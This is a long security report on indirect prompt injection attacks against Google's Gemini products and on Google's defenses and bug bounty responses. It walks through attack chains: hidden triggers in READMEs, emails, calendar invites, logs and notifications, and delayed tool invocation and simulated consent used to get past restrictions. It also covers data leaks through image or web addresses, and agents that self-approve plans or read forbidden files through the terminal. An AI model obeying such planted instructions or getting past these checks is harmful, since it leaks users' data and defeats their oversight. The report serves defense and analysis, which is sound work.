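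Google offers developers a scan that blocks an agent's action when it finds hidden instructions in a screenshot. A copy of Google's documentation from June 2026 lists the scan among the features that came with Gemini 3.5 Flash (Tech Dev Notes, 2026). The scan is off by default, and Google gives no reason. Google also publishes no detection rate or false alarm rate, which a developer would need to decide whether to turn it on. The documentation's section on the scan limits it to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and later models, so Gemini 3 Flash Preview apparently lacks it, though that model is still on the list of supported models.

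A scan of screenshots may also miss text sent separately, such as the page's address. Google's sample loop returns the address to the model as text, and HashJack showed that an attacker can hide instructions in it.

Google suggests adding a long set of standing instructions about confirmations to the prompt. The agent should prepare everything, such as a whole message, and stop just before the click that sends it. These instructions are a useful second layer, but they rely on the model to follow them, which is what an injection tries to prevent. Stopping there is also too late on a hostile page, which can transmit text as it is being typed.

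If the user refuses an action, the developer's program can end the task or send the model feedback and let it try something else, according to Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*. Ending the task is safer after a suspected injection, because the planted text is probably still on the screen.

### Missing test results, and Model Armor

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) lists instructions embedded in websites as a risk but gives no attack success rate. For safety results, Google relied on its evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Google's published email tests, the best attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 63.8% of conversations. Those tests involved text and a single function call, whereas a Computer Use agent reads images and takes many steps. The Computer Use model's extra training could also have made it more or less resistant.

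Google did publish the model's score on ordinary web tasks, which was 88.9% on the official leaderboard of the WebVoyager benchmark. A developer choosing between models could therefore compare how well they browse, but had no figure for how easily a web page could hijack them.

According to The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen*, Google described adversarial training against prompt injection for the later Gemini 3.5 Flash but published no research or red-team results to support its claims.

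Developers can add a filter such as Model Armor, which Google Cloud sells to screen prompts and responses. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, it barely reduced the fixed attack's success rate, and their search program still succeeded in 90% of scenarios. The agent also completed about a fifth fewer ordinary tasks with the filter on.

Unlike the fixed attack, the search program could see the filter's confidence scores, which gave it an advantage. Some of the test's authors worked at Google DeepMind, so it wasn't fully independent, but their affiliation makes a bias against Google's product unlikely.

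### Gemini CLI

Coding agents are attractive targets because they read code and documentation written by strangers, can run commands, and often work on machines that hold passwords and access keys. Google released Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, on 25 June 2025. Two days later, the security company Tracebit reported an injection flaw in it to Google.

The trigger was in a project's README file, inside the text of a standard software license that experienced programmers would be unlikely to read through. When the user asked about the project, Gemini first requested permission to run a harmless search command, which many users would allow for the rest of the session. The trigger then had Gemini run a longer command that began the same way but also sent the user's environment variables, which can include passwords and keys, to the attacker. Gemini CLI checked this command against the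 approved list too loosely and ran it without asking. Blank space inside the command pushed the harmful part out of view.

Google first rated the report P2/S4, then raised it to the more urgent P1/S1 on 23 July. Several other people independently found the weak check before Google released a fix on 25 July, four weeks after the report. The fixed version shows the whole command and asks for approval of each additional program it contains.

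Google's reply emphasized sandboxing, which confines an agent to a sealed-off part of the machine. Google said that users who choose not to use a sandbox see a permanent red warning. Tracebit pointed out that the sandbox was off by default, so most users would not have chosen to run without it. Tracebit also tried the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude and found neither vulnerable, partly because both checked commands more strictly.

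### Jules

Jules is a coding agent that works in the background on its own machine. Johann Rehberger, who had found the Bard flaw, reported several weaknesses in Jules to Google on 21 May 2025 and published them that August. His attacks began with text planted on a web page or in a GitHub issue, a public discussion thread attached to a software project.

In Embrace The Red's *Google Jules*, the planted text leads Jules to leak data through either an image link or its tool for reading websites. Jules normally proposes a plan and waits for the user's approval, but this attack finishes before any plan appears. In Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent*, the planted text has Jules download and run malware that gives the attacker control of the machine Jules runs on, which had unrestricted internet access.

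Plan approval offered little protection even when Jules asked for it. If the user didn't respond, Jules approved its own plan. The delay was at first 20 or 30 seconds (Rehberger's posts differ) and later two minutes. Tasks added afterward in the same session didn't need a plan.

Google asked to read the posts before publication, but when they appeared it hadn't told Rehberger which flaws it had fixed. Jules had just left its test phase, and as far as he could tell some of the weaknesses remained. Other companies' products had similar problems. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor among the tools Rehberger covered in the first half of that month.

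### Antigravity

Antigravity, a code editor with built-in agents that Google released in November 2025, draws on Windsurf, an editor whose code Google had licensed. Within about a week, Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* that it had inherited flaws he had reported to Windsurf in May. By default, the model decided which commands were safe to run without the user's approval. Antigravity also used tools connected through MCP, a standard way of linking agents to other software, without asking for confirmation. He got both Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to download and run a script from the internet inside Antigravity, so changing the model would not have solved the problem.

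PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a theft that began with an online programming guide containing a trigger in one-point type. Gemini collected access keys and code from the user's project, then had a browser agent open a web address that contained them. Two of Antigravity's protections should have stopped this. One barred Gemini from reading the file with the keys, but it didn't cover terminal commands, so Gemini used one to read the file. The other let the browser open only addresses on an allowlist, but Google's default list included a public service where anyone can record incoming requests.

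PromptArmor didn't report the flaw formally because Google had already acknowledged the risk. On its page of known issues, as quoted in a Hacker News discussion, Google conceded that the agent is cautious with sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement". Willison (2025) notes that known issues earn no reward. He also quotes a researcher who had reported a leak through images and whose report Google flagged as "intended behavior". According to AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), Google also told the finder of another injection flaw that it was out of scope. Google did say that it was working on fixes, and Analytics Insight's *Google's Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch* reports that the company promised to post updates publicly.

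Secure Mode, the strictest setting in Google's Antigravity, runs commands in a sandbox, restricts network access and keeps the agent from writing outside the project's folder. Researchers at Pillar Security found that one file-search tool ran before Secure Mode checked anything. According to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*, an injection could use that tool, together with the agent's permission to create files, to run any code the attacker chose. Pillar reported the flaw on 6 January 2026. Google fixed it on 28 February and paid a reward.

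Google's replies are fairly consistent. It fixed and paid for a flaw that broke a boundary it had promised to enforce, but called the result a known issue when the model's judgment was the only safeguard. This is a defensible way to run a reward program, since no single patch would end such reports, but it leaves users exposed in the default configuration.

Fixed rules also failed in Gemini CLI and Antigravity because they covered too little. Gemini CLI's check looked at only part of the command, Antigravity's file setting covered only one way of reading a file, and its Secure Mode missed a tool. Prompt injection can't alter how a deterministic check works, but an injected agent with a terminal can look for a route that the check doesn't cover.

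User approval has a comparable weakness. Odson and Morris (2026), in *Faking the Pipeline*, got Antigravity to leak an access key through an image after the user approved the agent's own harmless-sounding description of its action. An approval request protects the user only if the software shows the actual command and destination. The same applies to the intent statements in Computer Use, which developers might use as the approval question.

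### What a product fixes and the model passes on

A company that builds a chat window on the Gemini API does not automatically get Google's protection against image links that carry stolen data, or the second model and site limits that protect Chrome's agent. The image protection is part of the software that displays Gemini's answers, so each new product needs its own. Google has known about the problem since 2023. It fixed it in Bard, and by June 2025 Gemini in Workspace blocked external images altogether. But Jules and Antigravity both shipped without a fix, and the leak that Odson and Morris published in June 2026 used the same method.

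Some weaknesses come with the model. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, includes a set of "tag" characters that most programs don't display. Gemini can read instructions written in them, and Rehberger found Gemini 3 exceptionally good at it. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* (2025) shows Jules acting on a GitHub issue that contains harmful instructions the interface doesn't display, so a programmer who reviewed the text carefully would see nothing wrong.

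Rehberger first reported this behavior when Gemini was still called Bard. By his account, Google had not changed it in the model or the API as of November 2025, so every application built on Gemini inherits it. A developer can remove the invisible characters with a few lines of code before the text reaches Gemini. Google could do the same for everyone with little effect on legitimate text, which rarely needs these characters except in some flag emoji. A Computer Use agent that works only from screenshots should be safe from this trick, because the characters don't appear in screenshots.

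Google has begun to offer developers protection closer to that in its own products. In November 2026 it previewed a check that compares an agent's proposed tool call with the user's request, much as a second model does in Chrome. Like the screenshot scan, the check can help only developers who know to turn it on.

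## How did outside researchers get past the defenses in Gmail, Calendar and the Gemini app?

Outside researchers mostly got past these defenses by planting ordinary sentences in documents, emails, calendar invitations and phone notifications, where almost anyone can write. In the five main findings, published between early 2025 and June 2026, they looked for a moment, a tool or a kind of wording that a defense didn't cover. None of the findings describes using search programs like the ones Google runs against its own models.

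### False memories, early 2025

In late 2024 Johann Rehberger tested Gemini Advanced's new memory feature, which saves facts about a user and applies them in later conversations. As a partial defense, Gemini generally wouldn't call certain sensitive tools while it was processing untrusted data, and the memory tool seemed to be one of them. Rehberger describes how he got around this restriction in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

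He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. A planted passage made Gemini include an extra sentence in the summary, an instruction to save certain facts about the user if the next reply was a word such as "yes" or "no". Gemini then offered to tell him more about Einstein, which invited such a reply. When he answered, Gemini saved the false facts, and when he later asked his age, it gave the planted one.

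Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation. Gemini calls the tool one turn after it reads the document, when the newest message comes from the user, so the restriction doesn't apply. He had noticed the behavior in Bard in November 2023. In Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, he compares it to the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them.

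The victim could have noticed the attack, because the planted sentence was visible in the summary and Gemini showed a notice when it saved a memory. But the notice appeared only after the save, so Rehberger recommended requiring the user's confirmation before Gemini saves anything, and before every sensitive action once a conversation contains untrusted text. Google didn't publish its list of Workspace defenses, which included a confirmation step, until June 2025.

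Rehberger reported the memory flaw in December 2024, more than a year after he reported the delaying technique. Google rated the flaw low in both likelihood and impact and left it to the product team to decide on a fix. According to Techzine, the technique still worked because Google had restricted how Gemini displayed links, which closed the known route for getting data out, and then took no further steps against delayed tool use. An attack on memory doesn't need to get data out, because the damage stays in the victim's account.

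### Hidden text in email summaries, July 2025

The false security warning described in the section on Workspace resembles a real finding that an anonymous researcher submitted to 0din, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI systems. Figueroa (2025) published the details in *Phishing For Gemini* on 10 July 2025.

The attacker hides a paragraph in an email by making the text white or setting its font size to zero. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini ends its summary by warning that their Gmail password has been compromised and gives a phone number to call.

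The hidden paragraph was also labeled as an order from an administrator. Figueroa thinks this made Gemini give it priority, but he reports no test without the label, so the label's effect is unknown.

Google had described its layered defenses four weeks earlier. The link filter and the confirmation step don't apply to a false message with a phone number, so only the content classifiers, the reminders in the prompt and the hardened model could have stopped it. Figueroa pointed out that similar attacks dated from 2024 and still worked despite Google's mitigations. According to TechBriefly (2025), Google replied that it was strengthening its defenses and had seen no evidence of the attack in the wild.

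Figueroa suggested that Google remove invisible text before it reaches Gemini. That is a good fix for this particular trick, because the text can't change how a fixed rule in code works. It would not stop a trigger in small but visible print at the end of a long newsletter. He also suggested scanning summaries for phone numbers and urgent security language, which would catch some visible triggers but would also flag harmless summaries, such as one that includes a plumber's phone number.

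He rated the social impact as moderate, since the attack can spread through bulk email but works only if the victim acts. Newsletters and automated ticketing systems worry him more, because an attacker who takes over one such account could send the hidden text to thousands of people who already trust the sender.

### "Invitation Is All You Need", August 2025

Nassi, Cohen and Yair, of Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, went much further than changing a summary. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes 14 attack scenarios against Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones and Google Assistant. Most of the experiments began with a calendar invitation that had a trigger in its title. The attacker needed the victim's email address, and the victim had to ask Gemini about upcoming events.

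Gemini already had a defense against one part of the system taking over another. A main model, the orchestrator, plans the work and hands tasks to separate agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and other services. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent does not share its working context. But an agent has to return its results, and the results of reading a calendar include event titles, so the trigger reached the orchestrator as part of a correct answer.

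The researchers combined this with delayed tool invocation. In the smart-home demonstration, the user asked for the week's events and then thanked Gemini, and the thanks triggered Gemini to open the apartment's windows through Google Home. Other invitations made it start the boiler or turn on the lights.

On Android phones, Gemini could also open other apps. One invitation made it open a web page when the user said thanks. This gave the researchers the phone's IP address, and so its approximate location, and started a file download. Another invitation made Gemini join a Zoom meeting that streamed the victim's video. The researchers also combined two invitations to steal data. One had Gemini write a web address containing the titles of the user's meetings, and the other had it open that address, which sent six titles to a server that records incoming requests. They stole the subject line of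 a private email in a similar way.

The paper describes no new experiment for three of the 14 scenarios. Because Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project in one test, the researchers inferred that phishing would also work. They relied on Rehberger's work for the false memories scenario, and reasoned that the email theft could be extended into a worm that mails itself to the victim's contacts. However, they write that they recorded videos of all 14 scenarios.

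The researchers reported their work through Google's reward program on 22 February 2025. According to the paper, the defenses Google described that June were either ineffective or not yet in place during the tests. In its statement for publication, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of attacks working on their own accounts, and described a high-priority effort in response. Google extended user confirmation to more actions, including those that control devices or cross from one app to another, improved its detection of suspicious links, and deployed a classifier for planted instructions.

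Google tested these changes by rerunning the researchers' prompts along with many variations. The tests showed that the reported attacks had stopped working, but the tests weren't adaptive.

### Risk ratings before and after

Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario with a method adapted from a car industry security standard. The impact of an attack is its worst score for money, daily operations, safety or privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The scores cover equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and what the victim has to do. For most of the attacks the average is

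(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

which counts as "very likely" because it is at least 2.4. A matrix then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

| Scenarios | Risk as tested | Estimated risk with new guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming the user's video, opening windows, stealing email, email worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive messages, starting the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
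| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| False memories | Low | Very low |

The researchers report that 73% of the threats rate high or above, but by their list it is 10 of 14, or 71%. They demonstrated the Zoom attack through both Calendar and Gmail, and counting it twice would give 11 of 15, or 73%.

The ratings in the last column are estimates of the risk if a developer adopted five guardrails that the researchers propose. Of these, only user confirmation clearly overlaps with what Google said it had done. The abstract refers to deployed mitigations, but the researchers didn't retest Gemini after Google's changes.

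The estimate also depends on how hard the researchers expect attacks to become. They assume that getting past the guardrails would take an AI expert, a cluster of specialized processors, detailed knowledge of the defenses and months of preparation. These assumptions lower the likelihood score to 7/6, or about 1.17, just below the 1.2 that separates "unlikely" from "moderately likely". If any one of the six factors were scored one point easier for the attacker, all six medium risks would become high.

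That assumption looks too optimistic. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, a search program broke several defenses around Gemini 2.5 Pro within a few dozen queries. Yair found a way around one of Google's actual fixes by trial and error and reported it to Google less than two months after the company's statement.

### A calendar event that leaks the calendar, January 2026

The attack Miggo Security found also began with an invitation, but its effect was much harder to notice than a window opening. The event's description contained instructions that did nothing until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about the schedule, such as whether Saturday was free. Gemini then summarized the user's meetings for a particular day, wrote the summary into a new event that the attacker could often read, and told the user that the time was free.

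The planted text was visible but not obviously an attack. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* quotes Miggo as calling it "plausible as a user request", and people do ask assistants to summarize a day and put the result in an event. The request was harmful only because an attacker had written it and could read the resulting event.

This makes the attack hard for a content classifier to detect. User confirmation would have been a better defense, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that Gemini asked for approval. Google's example of a risky calendar operation was deletion, and adding an event to the user's own calendar may not have counted as risky.

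Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reports that Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, said the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the SafeBreach work. Google confirmed the vulnerability and added protections, but the accounts don't describe them.

### Notifications and simulated consent, June 2026

Nassi and colleagues had warned that assistants that summarize notifications would be a new target. On 3 June, SafeBreach (2026) published an attack of this kind, again based on Yair's research. The trigger arrives as a message in WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram or another app.

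Gemini on Android can read notifications to the user, so an attacker could have it read out a fake message that seemed to come from a friend. The attacker didn't need to know the friend's name. Security Affairs' *Fake Context Alignment* explains that the trigger told Gemini to use the first real sender it found among the notifications, so the same text would work on many people.

Making Gemini take actions was harder, because Google had by then added a defense against delayed tool invocation. When a user said "yes", the defense checked whether that answer made sense as a reply to Gemini's last message. Yair tested the check until he understood how it worked, then devised a technique he calls Fake Context Alignment, which simulates the user's consent.

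According to The Hacker News (2026), he used it to store a false name in Gemini's memory, which the calendar attacks had never achieved. The memory is tied to the account, so the false name carried over from the phone to the user's other devices. He also set up a recurring task that read the victim's recent messages at 8 p.m. every day. Both changes would remain after the conversation ended, and a user who never checked the list of memories or scheduled tasks might not find them.

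SafeBreach reported the attack on 17 August 2025. Google treated it as a high priority and confirmed on 14 November that better content classifiers had mitigated both the notification injections and the bypass of its earlier fix. Google made the change on its servers, so users didn't have to update anything.

Google's fix is a little surprising. The attack succeeded because software wrongly treated an action as approved by the user, but Google responded by improving its detection of malicious text. Better detection should stop many malicious notifications before they reach Gemini. If one gets through, the user is still safer if the software names the exact action and asks for approval, much as Rehberger recommended in early 2025.

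### Why the attacks kept working

Delaying the action worked in three of the five cases because the defenses relied too much on timing. Untrusted text stays in the conversation after the user sends another message, but Gemini's restrictions seem to have loosened as if it didn't. Nassi and colleagues propose a policy that would keep Gemini from starting another agent or changing its memory after it has used a tool that retrieves outside data. This firm rule would have blocked most of their attacks. It would also interfere with ordinary requests, such as adding a dinner to the calendar after reading a friend's email about it, so a product would probably have to ask for confirmation instead.

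Hidden text helped in the email attack because the model read text that the person couldn't see. The calendar attacks show that an attacker may not need to hide anything, because someone who asks Gemini about Saturday has no reason to open the invitation and read its description. As people rely more on summaries, they read less of the visible text too, so stripping invisible characters becomes less useful.

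Researchers also found new ways to get data out as Google closed old ones. Data leaked from Bard through images. Once Google restricted images and links, Nassi and colleagues had Gemini open a browser. After Google tightened its handling of web addresses and confirmations, Miggo used a calendar event. These tools all had legitimate purposes, and any tool that writes to a place another person can read could also leak data, so a list of blocked channels will tend to lag behind the product's features.

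Instructions that resemble ordinary requests are probably the hardest to detect. A classifier has little basis for flagging "summarize my Tuesday meetings", since the same words are harmless in the user's own message. The signs of an attack are that the words came from a stranger's invitation, or that the user had asked only whether Saturday was free. Google now uses an agent that compares proposed actions with the user's request, and a similar check would have had a good chance of stopping Miggo's attack.

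Nassi and colleagues suggest a related test, in which the software would work out what Gemini would do with and without the outside data and ask the user to confirm if the results differed. Nasr and colleagues broke MELON, a defense that also compares two runs, so an adaptive attacker might get past this test too.

### What Google's bug bounty rewards

Google's reward program for AI products pays up to $20,000, but SecurityWeek reported that it excludes prompt injections. Taken literally, this would exclude nearly everything described here. But Google paid Pillar Security for the Antigravity flaw, which suggests that the exclusion covers only cases where Gemini follows a planted instruction, not those where the attack also breaches a boundary Google meant to enforce.

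Google's response times reflected the same distinction. Rehberger's false memories and the SafeBreach attacks relied on the same delaying technique. Google gave the false memories a low rating but treated the SafeBreach attacks, which opened windows and set up a daily task to read someone's messages, as high priority. The difference is partly reasonable, since a false nickname does less harm than a stolen inbox. But it left the technique without a direct fix for more than a year after Rehberger first reported it, until other researchers had used it for something worse.

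Rules like these encourage researchers to present a dramatic consequence instead of a general weakness. False summaries also fit these rules poorly, because Gemini takes no forbidden action and no data leaves the account. The researcher who found the email attack reported it to Mozilla's program instead of Google's. Nobody has published the reason, but a researcher with a similar finding would have little financial incentive to report it to Google.

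### Demonstrations or real attacks?

All five findings were demonstrations, and nobody has reported criminals using any of them. Nassi and colleagues experimented only on their own accounts. As of July 2025, Google had found no sign of the email attack in real use, and TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited the notification attack in the real world.

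Google runs Gmail and Gemini, so it can look for the attack across many accounts, although it hasn't described how it searched. Researchers at a security company can't see other people's conversations with Gemini, so their finding no evidence carries much less weight. Victims are also unlikely to report an attack they never noticed, such as an extra entry in a busy calendar.

The email attack is the closest to real use. Barracuda found phishing emails in which criminals had taken up the idea, but this doesn't show that any of the emails worked on Gemini.

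## What went wrong in Cloud Assist, search personalization and Gemini Enterprise?

Between December 2024 and June 2025, two security companies reported four flaws in which Gemini followed instructions in material it should have used only as information, including server logs and a user's past searches. Google fixed all four. In the fixes it has described, Google removed a route for the attack instead of training Gemini to resist it.

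Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) calls three of the flaws the Gemini Trifecta. One was in Gemini Cloud Assist, one was in a version of Gemini that tailored its answers to a person's search history, and one was in the tool that Gemini uses to fetch web pages.

### Instructions in a server log

When a server logs a web request, it records some text that the sender chose. For example, browsers normally identify themselves in the User-Agent header, but a sender can write anything there. Cloud Assist reads these raw entries when it summarizes a log.

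Tenable's researchers sent a request with a trigger in that header to a test program on Google's cloud. The trigger began with characters that ended the log field early, so Gemini read the rest as an instruction. When the mock victim asked Gemini to explain the log entry, Gemini's summary contained the attacker's message and a phishing link. The victim could see the trigger only by expanding a section labeled "Additional prompt details". A general question, such as why an app was failing for some users, could also lead Gemini to the entry.

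The attacker needed no account and could have sent the same request to every public service on Google's cloud. Tenable also says it "should be possible" for a trigger to make Gemini list a company's cloud resources and put the list into a link, but the only harm Tenable demonstrated was phishing.

To fix the vulnerability, Google stopped displaying clickable links in log summaries. Administrators now see the address as plain text, so they can see where it leads. The fix took eleven weeks from the first report, according to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025).

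The fix doesn't keep planted text away from Gemini, so an attacker could still plant a false diagnosis that tells an administrator to loosen a security setting, which would need no link. The log field trick closely resembles SQL injection, and Google's own framework suggested in 2023 that developers adapt defenses against SQL injection. Neutralizing the special characters would keep a trigger inside its field, but Gemini might still follow an instruction it read there.

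### Searches the user never made

The attack on search personalization began when the victim visited a malicious website. A script on the page began redirecting the browser to Google Search with a query the attacker had written, then cancelled the redirect. If the timing was right, Google recorded the search but the victim stayed on the page. Gemini didn't process queries that were too long or contained certain characters, so the researchers spread their instructions over several searches. They also repeated the instructions many times, which made the attack more reliable against a long search history.

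Together, the searches formed an instruction for Gemini to answer a greeting with a link whose address contained the user's saved information (Gemini's memory of that person). The attack could also expose the user's location. If the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker.

Most published defenses depend on telling the user's words apart from everyone else's, and here the two were mixed. A planted search appears in the user's history, so a reminder to ignore instructions in retrieved content gives Gemini little basis for rejecting it. This problem resembles cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send requests in the visitor's name.

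Google rolled back the vulnerable model and continued to harden the related features. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025) records that Tenable reported the flaw on 4 April 2025, that Google was still working on it three months later, on 10 July, and that Tenable postponed publication to 25 July at Google's request. Rolling back the model removed the immediate risk, but it doesn't show that Google had found a way for a personalized model to recognize searches that the user never made.

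### A web request that carried data out

The browsing tool let an attacker extract data without a click, by having Gemini fetch a page whose address contained the data. Tenable's researchers first told Gemini to send the saved information to an outside site, and Gemini refused. They then used "Show thinking", which displays Gemini's reasoning, to see the form of the internal call that starts the tool. They wrote their instruction in that form, with a placeholder for the private data. Gemini filled in the placeholder and requested the page, and the researchers' server recorded the data.

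Tenable had already noticed that Gemini sent links through a google.com address, cut off suspicious output and no longer displayed outside images. These defenses protect the answer that the user sees, but this leak happened in a request that Gemini made before it answered. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* adds that the tool didn't check the destination well enough and didn't ask the user for confirmation. Nassi and colleagues had reported a similar leak through opened web addresses two months earlier.

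An attacker could use this flaw only to get data out, and still needed a way to get instructions into Gemini. Tenable gives a test prompt as its example and doesn't report how often the method worked.

Google patched the flaw in nine weeks, and Tenable confirmed that it could no longer reproduce the attack. Google says only that it now prevents exfiltration from browsing in indirect prompt injections, so the patch could be a fixed rule about addresses, better detection or both. A fixed rule, like the one in Chrome's agent, would be safer because Gemini had refused a request in plain English and then carried out much the same request in another form.

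### One document in a company-wide search

GeminiJack, an attack Noma Security published on 8 December 2025, turned an ordinary office search into data theft. Gemini Enterprise lets employees ask questions about their company's email, calendars, documents and other sources in one place. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks for relevant material and adds it to the model's prompt. Administrators choose the sources, and the system can then access them for every employee's question.

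Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* sets out the chain:

1. The attacker shares a document, or sends an email or invitation, that contains hidden instructions.
2. An employee searches for something related, and the retrieval software adds the attacker's text to the prompt.
3. Gemini follows the instructions and searches the company's data for sensitive terms.
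4. Gemini puts the results into the address of an image on the attacker's server. The employee's browser tries to load the image and so delivers the results.

In an example from SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, the attacker shares a document about budgets without triggering a notification. When an employee later asks to see the budgets, Gemini gives the right information but also searches for documents containing words such as "salary" or "API key".

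Noma called this a zero-click attack, which is fair because nobody had to open the document. But the attacker had to guess what employees would search for and wait for one of them to run a matching search.

Gemini Enterprise lacked the block on external images that Google announced for Gemini in Workspace in June 2025, around the time Noma reported its finding. It could read the same kinds of email and documents, but data could still be sent out in an image address.

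Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, its service for building search tools, interact with the systems that index and retrieve documents. It also separated the two products, which no longer share model workflows or RAG. Noma said in its post that the fix addressed the "core issue" of confusing instructions with content. But Sasi Levi, Noma's research lead, told SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details, so Noma has little basis for saying how thorough the fix is. The separation limits how far one planted document can reach, but it doesn't explain why Gemini Enterprise would now ignore the instructions inside it.

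### Missing layers

The table compares the four flaws with the protections Google has published for its own products. Google published most of these protections after Tenable reported its findings, so a missing one doesn't mean Google broke a promise.

| Flaw | Where the text came from | What Gemini could reach | Way out | Missing or insufficient layer | What Google changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
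| Cloud Assist | A header in a server log | Cloud resources and their settings | Link in the summary | Link filter | The display of links |
| Search personalization | Searches planted in the user's history | Saved information, location | Link in the answer | Link filter | The model, by rolling it back |
| Browsing tool | Any successful injection | Saved information, location | Web request by Gemini | Address rule, confirmation | Not disclosed |
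| Gemini Enterprise | A document, email or invitation | Connected company data | Image address | Image blocking | Retrieval, indexing and product separation |

Google's content classifiers would have been a less certain protection, because Google describes them as checking emails and files, and log headers and past searches are neither. Each time a product gives Gemini a new source of text, someone has to consider whether a stranger could write to it.

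Broad access then determined how much data an attacker could take after a successful trigger. Under Google's principles for agents, an agent's powers should be limited to what each request needs, but Gemini Enterprise could search all its connected sources whatever the employee had asked. A budget question doesn't require a search for API keys. The software could set the search terms from the employee's question before Gemini reads any documents, much as CaMeL fixes a plan in advance, which would prevent the attacker's second search. Some legitimate questions would get worse answers, as they do with CaMeL.

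Blocking images also stops only one way of getting data out. AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise*, a catalog entry on the product, lists internet access and the ability to act in Gmail, Google Drive and the project-tracking tool Jira. A trigger could direct Gemini to send data out through any of these, so each needs its own limit.

### Related flaws in 2026

No new injection flaw in Cloud Assist, search personalization or Gemini Enterprise seems to have become public in 2026. The three closest disclosures concern other Google products for building and running agents, and two of them don't involve prompt injection.

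In January, The Hacker News reported that the security company XM Cyber had found ways for someone with minimal permissions to take over highly privileged service accounts in Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI developers. The intruder could then read chat sessions, a model's stored memories and possibly sensitive files. Google responded that the services were "working as intended", which leaves customers to check who has even basic access.

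SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) describes a comparable flaw in Google's platform for building chatbots. Researchers at Varonis found that all the agents in a project ran their custom code in one shared environment with excessive privileges. An attacker who could edit one agent could take control of the rest, copy chat logs and steal credentials. Google patched the flaw between April and June 2026.

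The third case does start with an injection. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* traces an attack from a public GitHub issue to Editor access on a Google Cloud project. The researchers exploited the official GitHub automation for Gemini CLI, which exposed a credentials file and had a faulty list of permitted tools. As with GeminiJack, the attacker gained far more access than the task required.

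### How serious were the flaws?

Tenable and Noma sell security products, so their descriptions of the danger deserve more caution than their demonstrations. Tenable warned of "severe privacy risks" in its post, but in its advisories it rated the Cloud Assist and search flaws Medium and only the browsing flaw High. Those ratings are reasonable, because the first two attacks needed the victim to click a link. Tenable published the Cloud Assist flaw six months before it gave all three flaws a joint name in September 2025, and Google had fixed them all by that September.

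In Security Boulevard's *Indirect Malicious Prompt Technique Targets Google Gemini Enterprise* (2025), Noma's Levi claimed that an attacker could easily take entire document repositories. The attack doesn't support that claim. Gemini passes on only what it finds in a search, and an image address holds a limited amount of text, so emptying a repository would take many successful searches.

Levi also said the only way to stop such attacks is an extra layer that analyzes prompts. Noma advertises its platform as a way to "secure and govern your AI and Agents", as TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution* points out. Blocking external images would have stopped this leak without analyzing prompts. Detectors that analyze prompts did badly in Nasr and colleagues' adaptive tests.

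Some of the press coverage exaggerated too. Ticong (2025), in *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*, wrote that "millions of users were affected" and that Google was scrambling to contain the flaw, but SC Media dates the fix to the month before. The millions can at most be the number of people who used the affected products, since nobody seems to have reported a theft.

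Google didn't dispute the findings. It paid Tenable a bounty for each of its three reports and confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate. Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, has since warned more generally in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) that one poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent into "an unauthorized conduit" for attackers.

The demonstrations used mock victims and test environments, and there is no public evidence that criminals exploited any of the four flaws. Planted text can remain in a log or search history for a while after an attack, so Google or its customers could have searched the remaining entries for earlier attempts. Neither Google's descriptions of its fixes nor Tenable's timelines mention such a search. A theft through Gemini Enterprise would have been harder for a company to notice, because the browser's request for the image looks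 like ordinary web traffic.

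## Do outside results contradict Google's numbers?

Outside results mostly don't contradict Google's numbers. Google concedes that no model is completely immune to injected instructions, and both Google and outside testers have found that attackers who keep trying usually succeed. The attack success rates outsiders report for Gemini range from 8.5% to 100%, but much of that spread comes from counting different things. The outside tests are most useful for attacks Google has published nothing about, such as those that arrive through screenshots or group chats.

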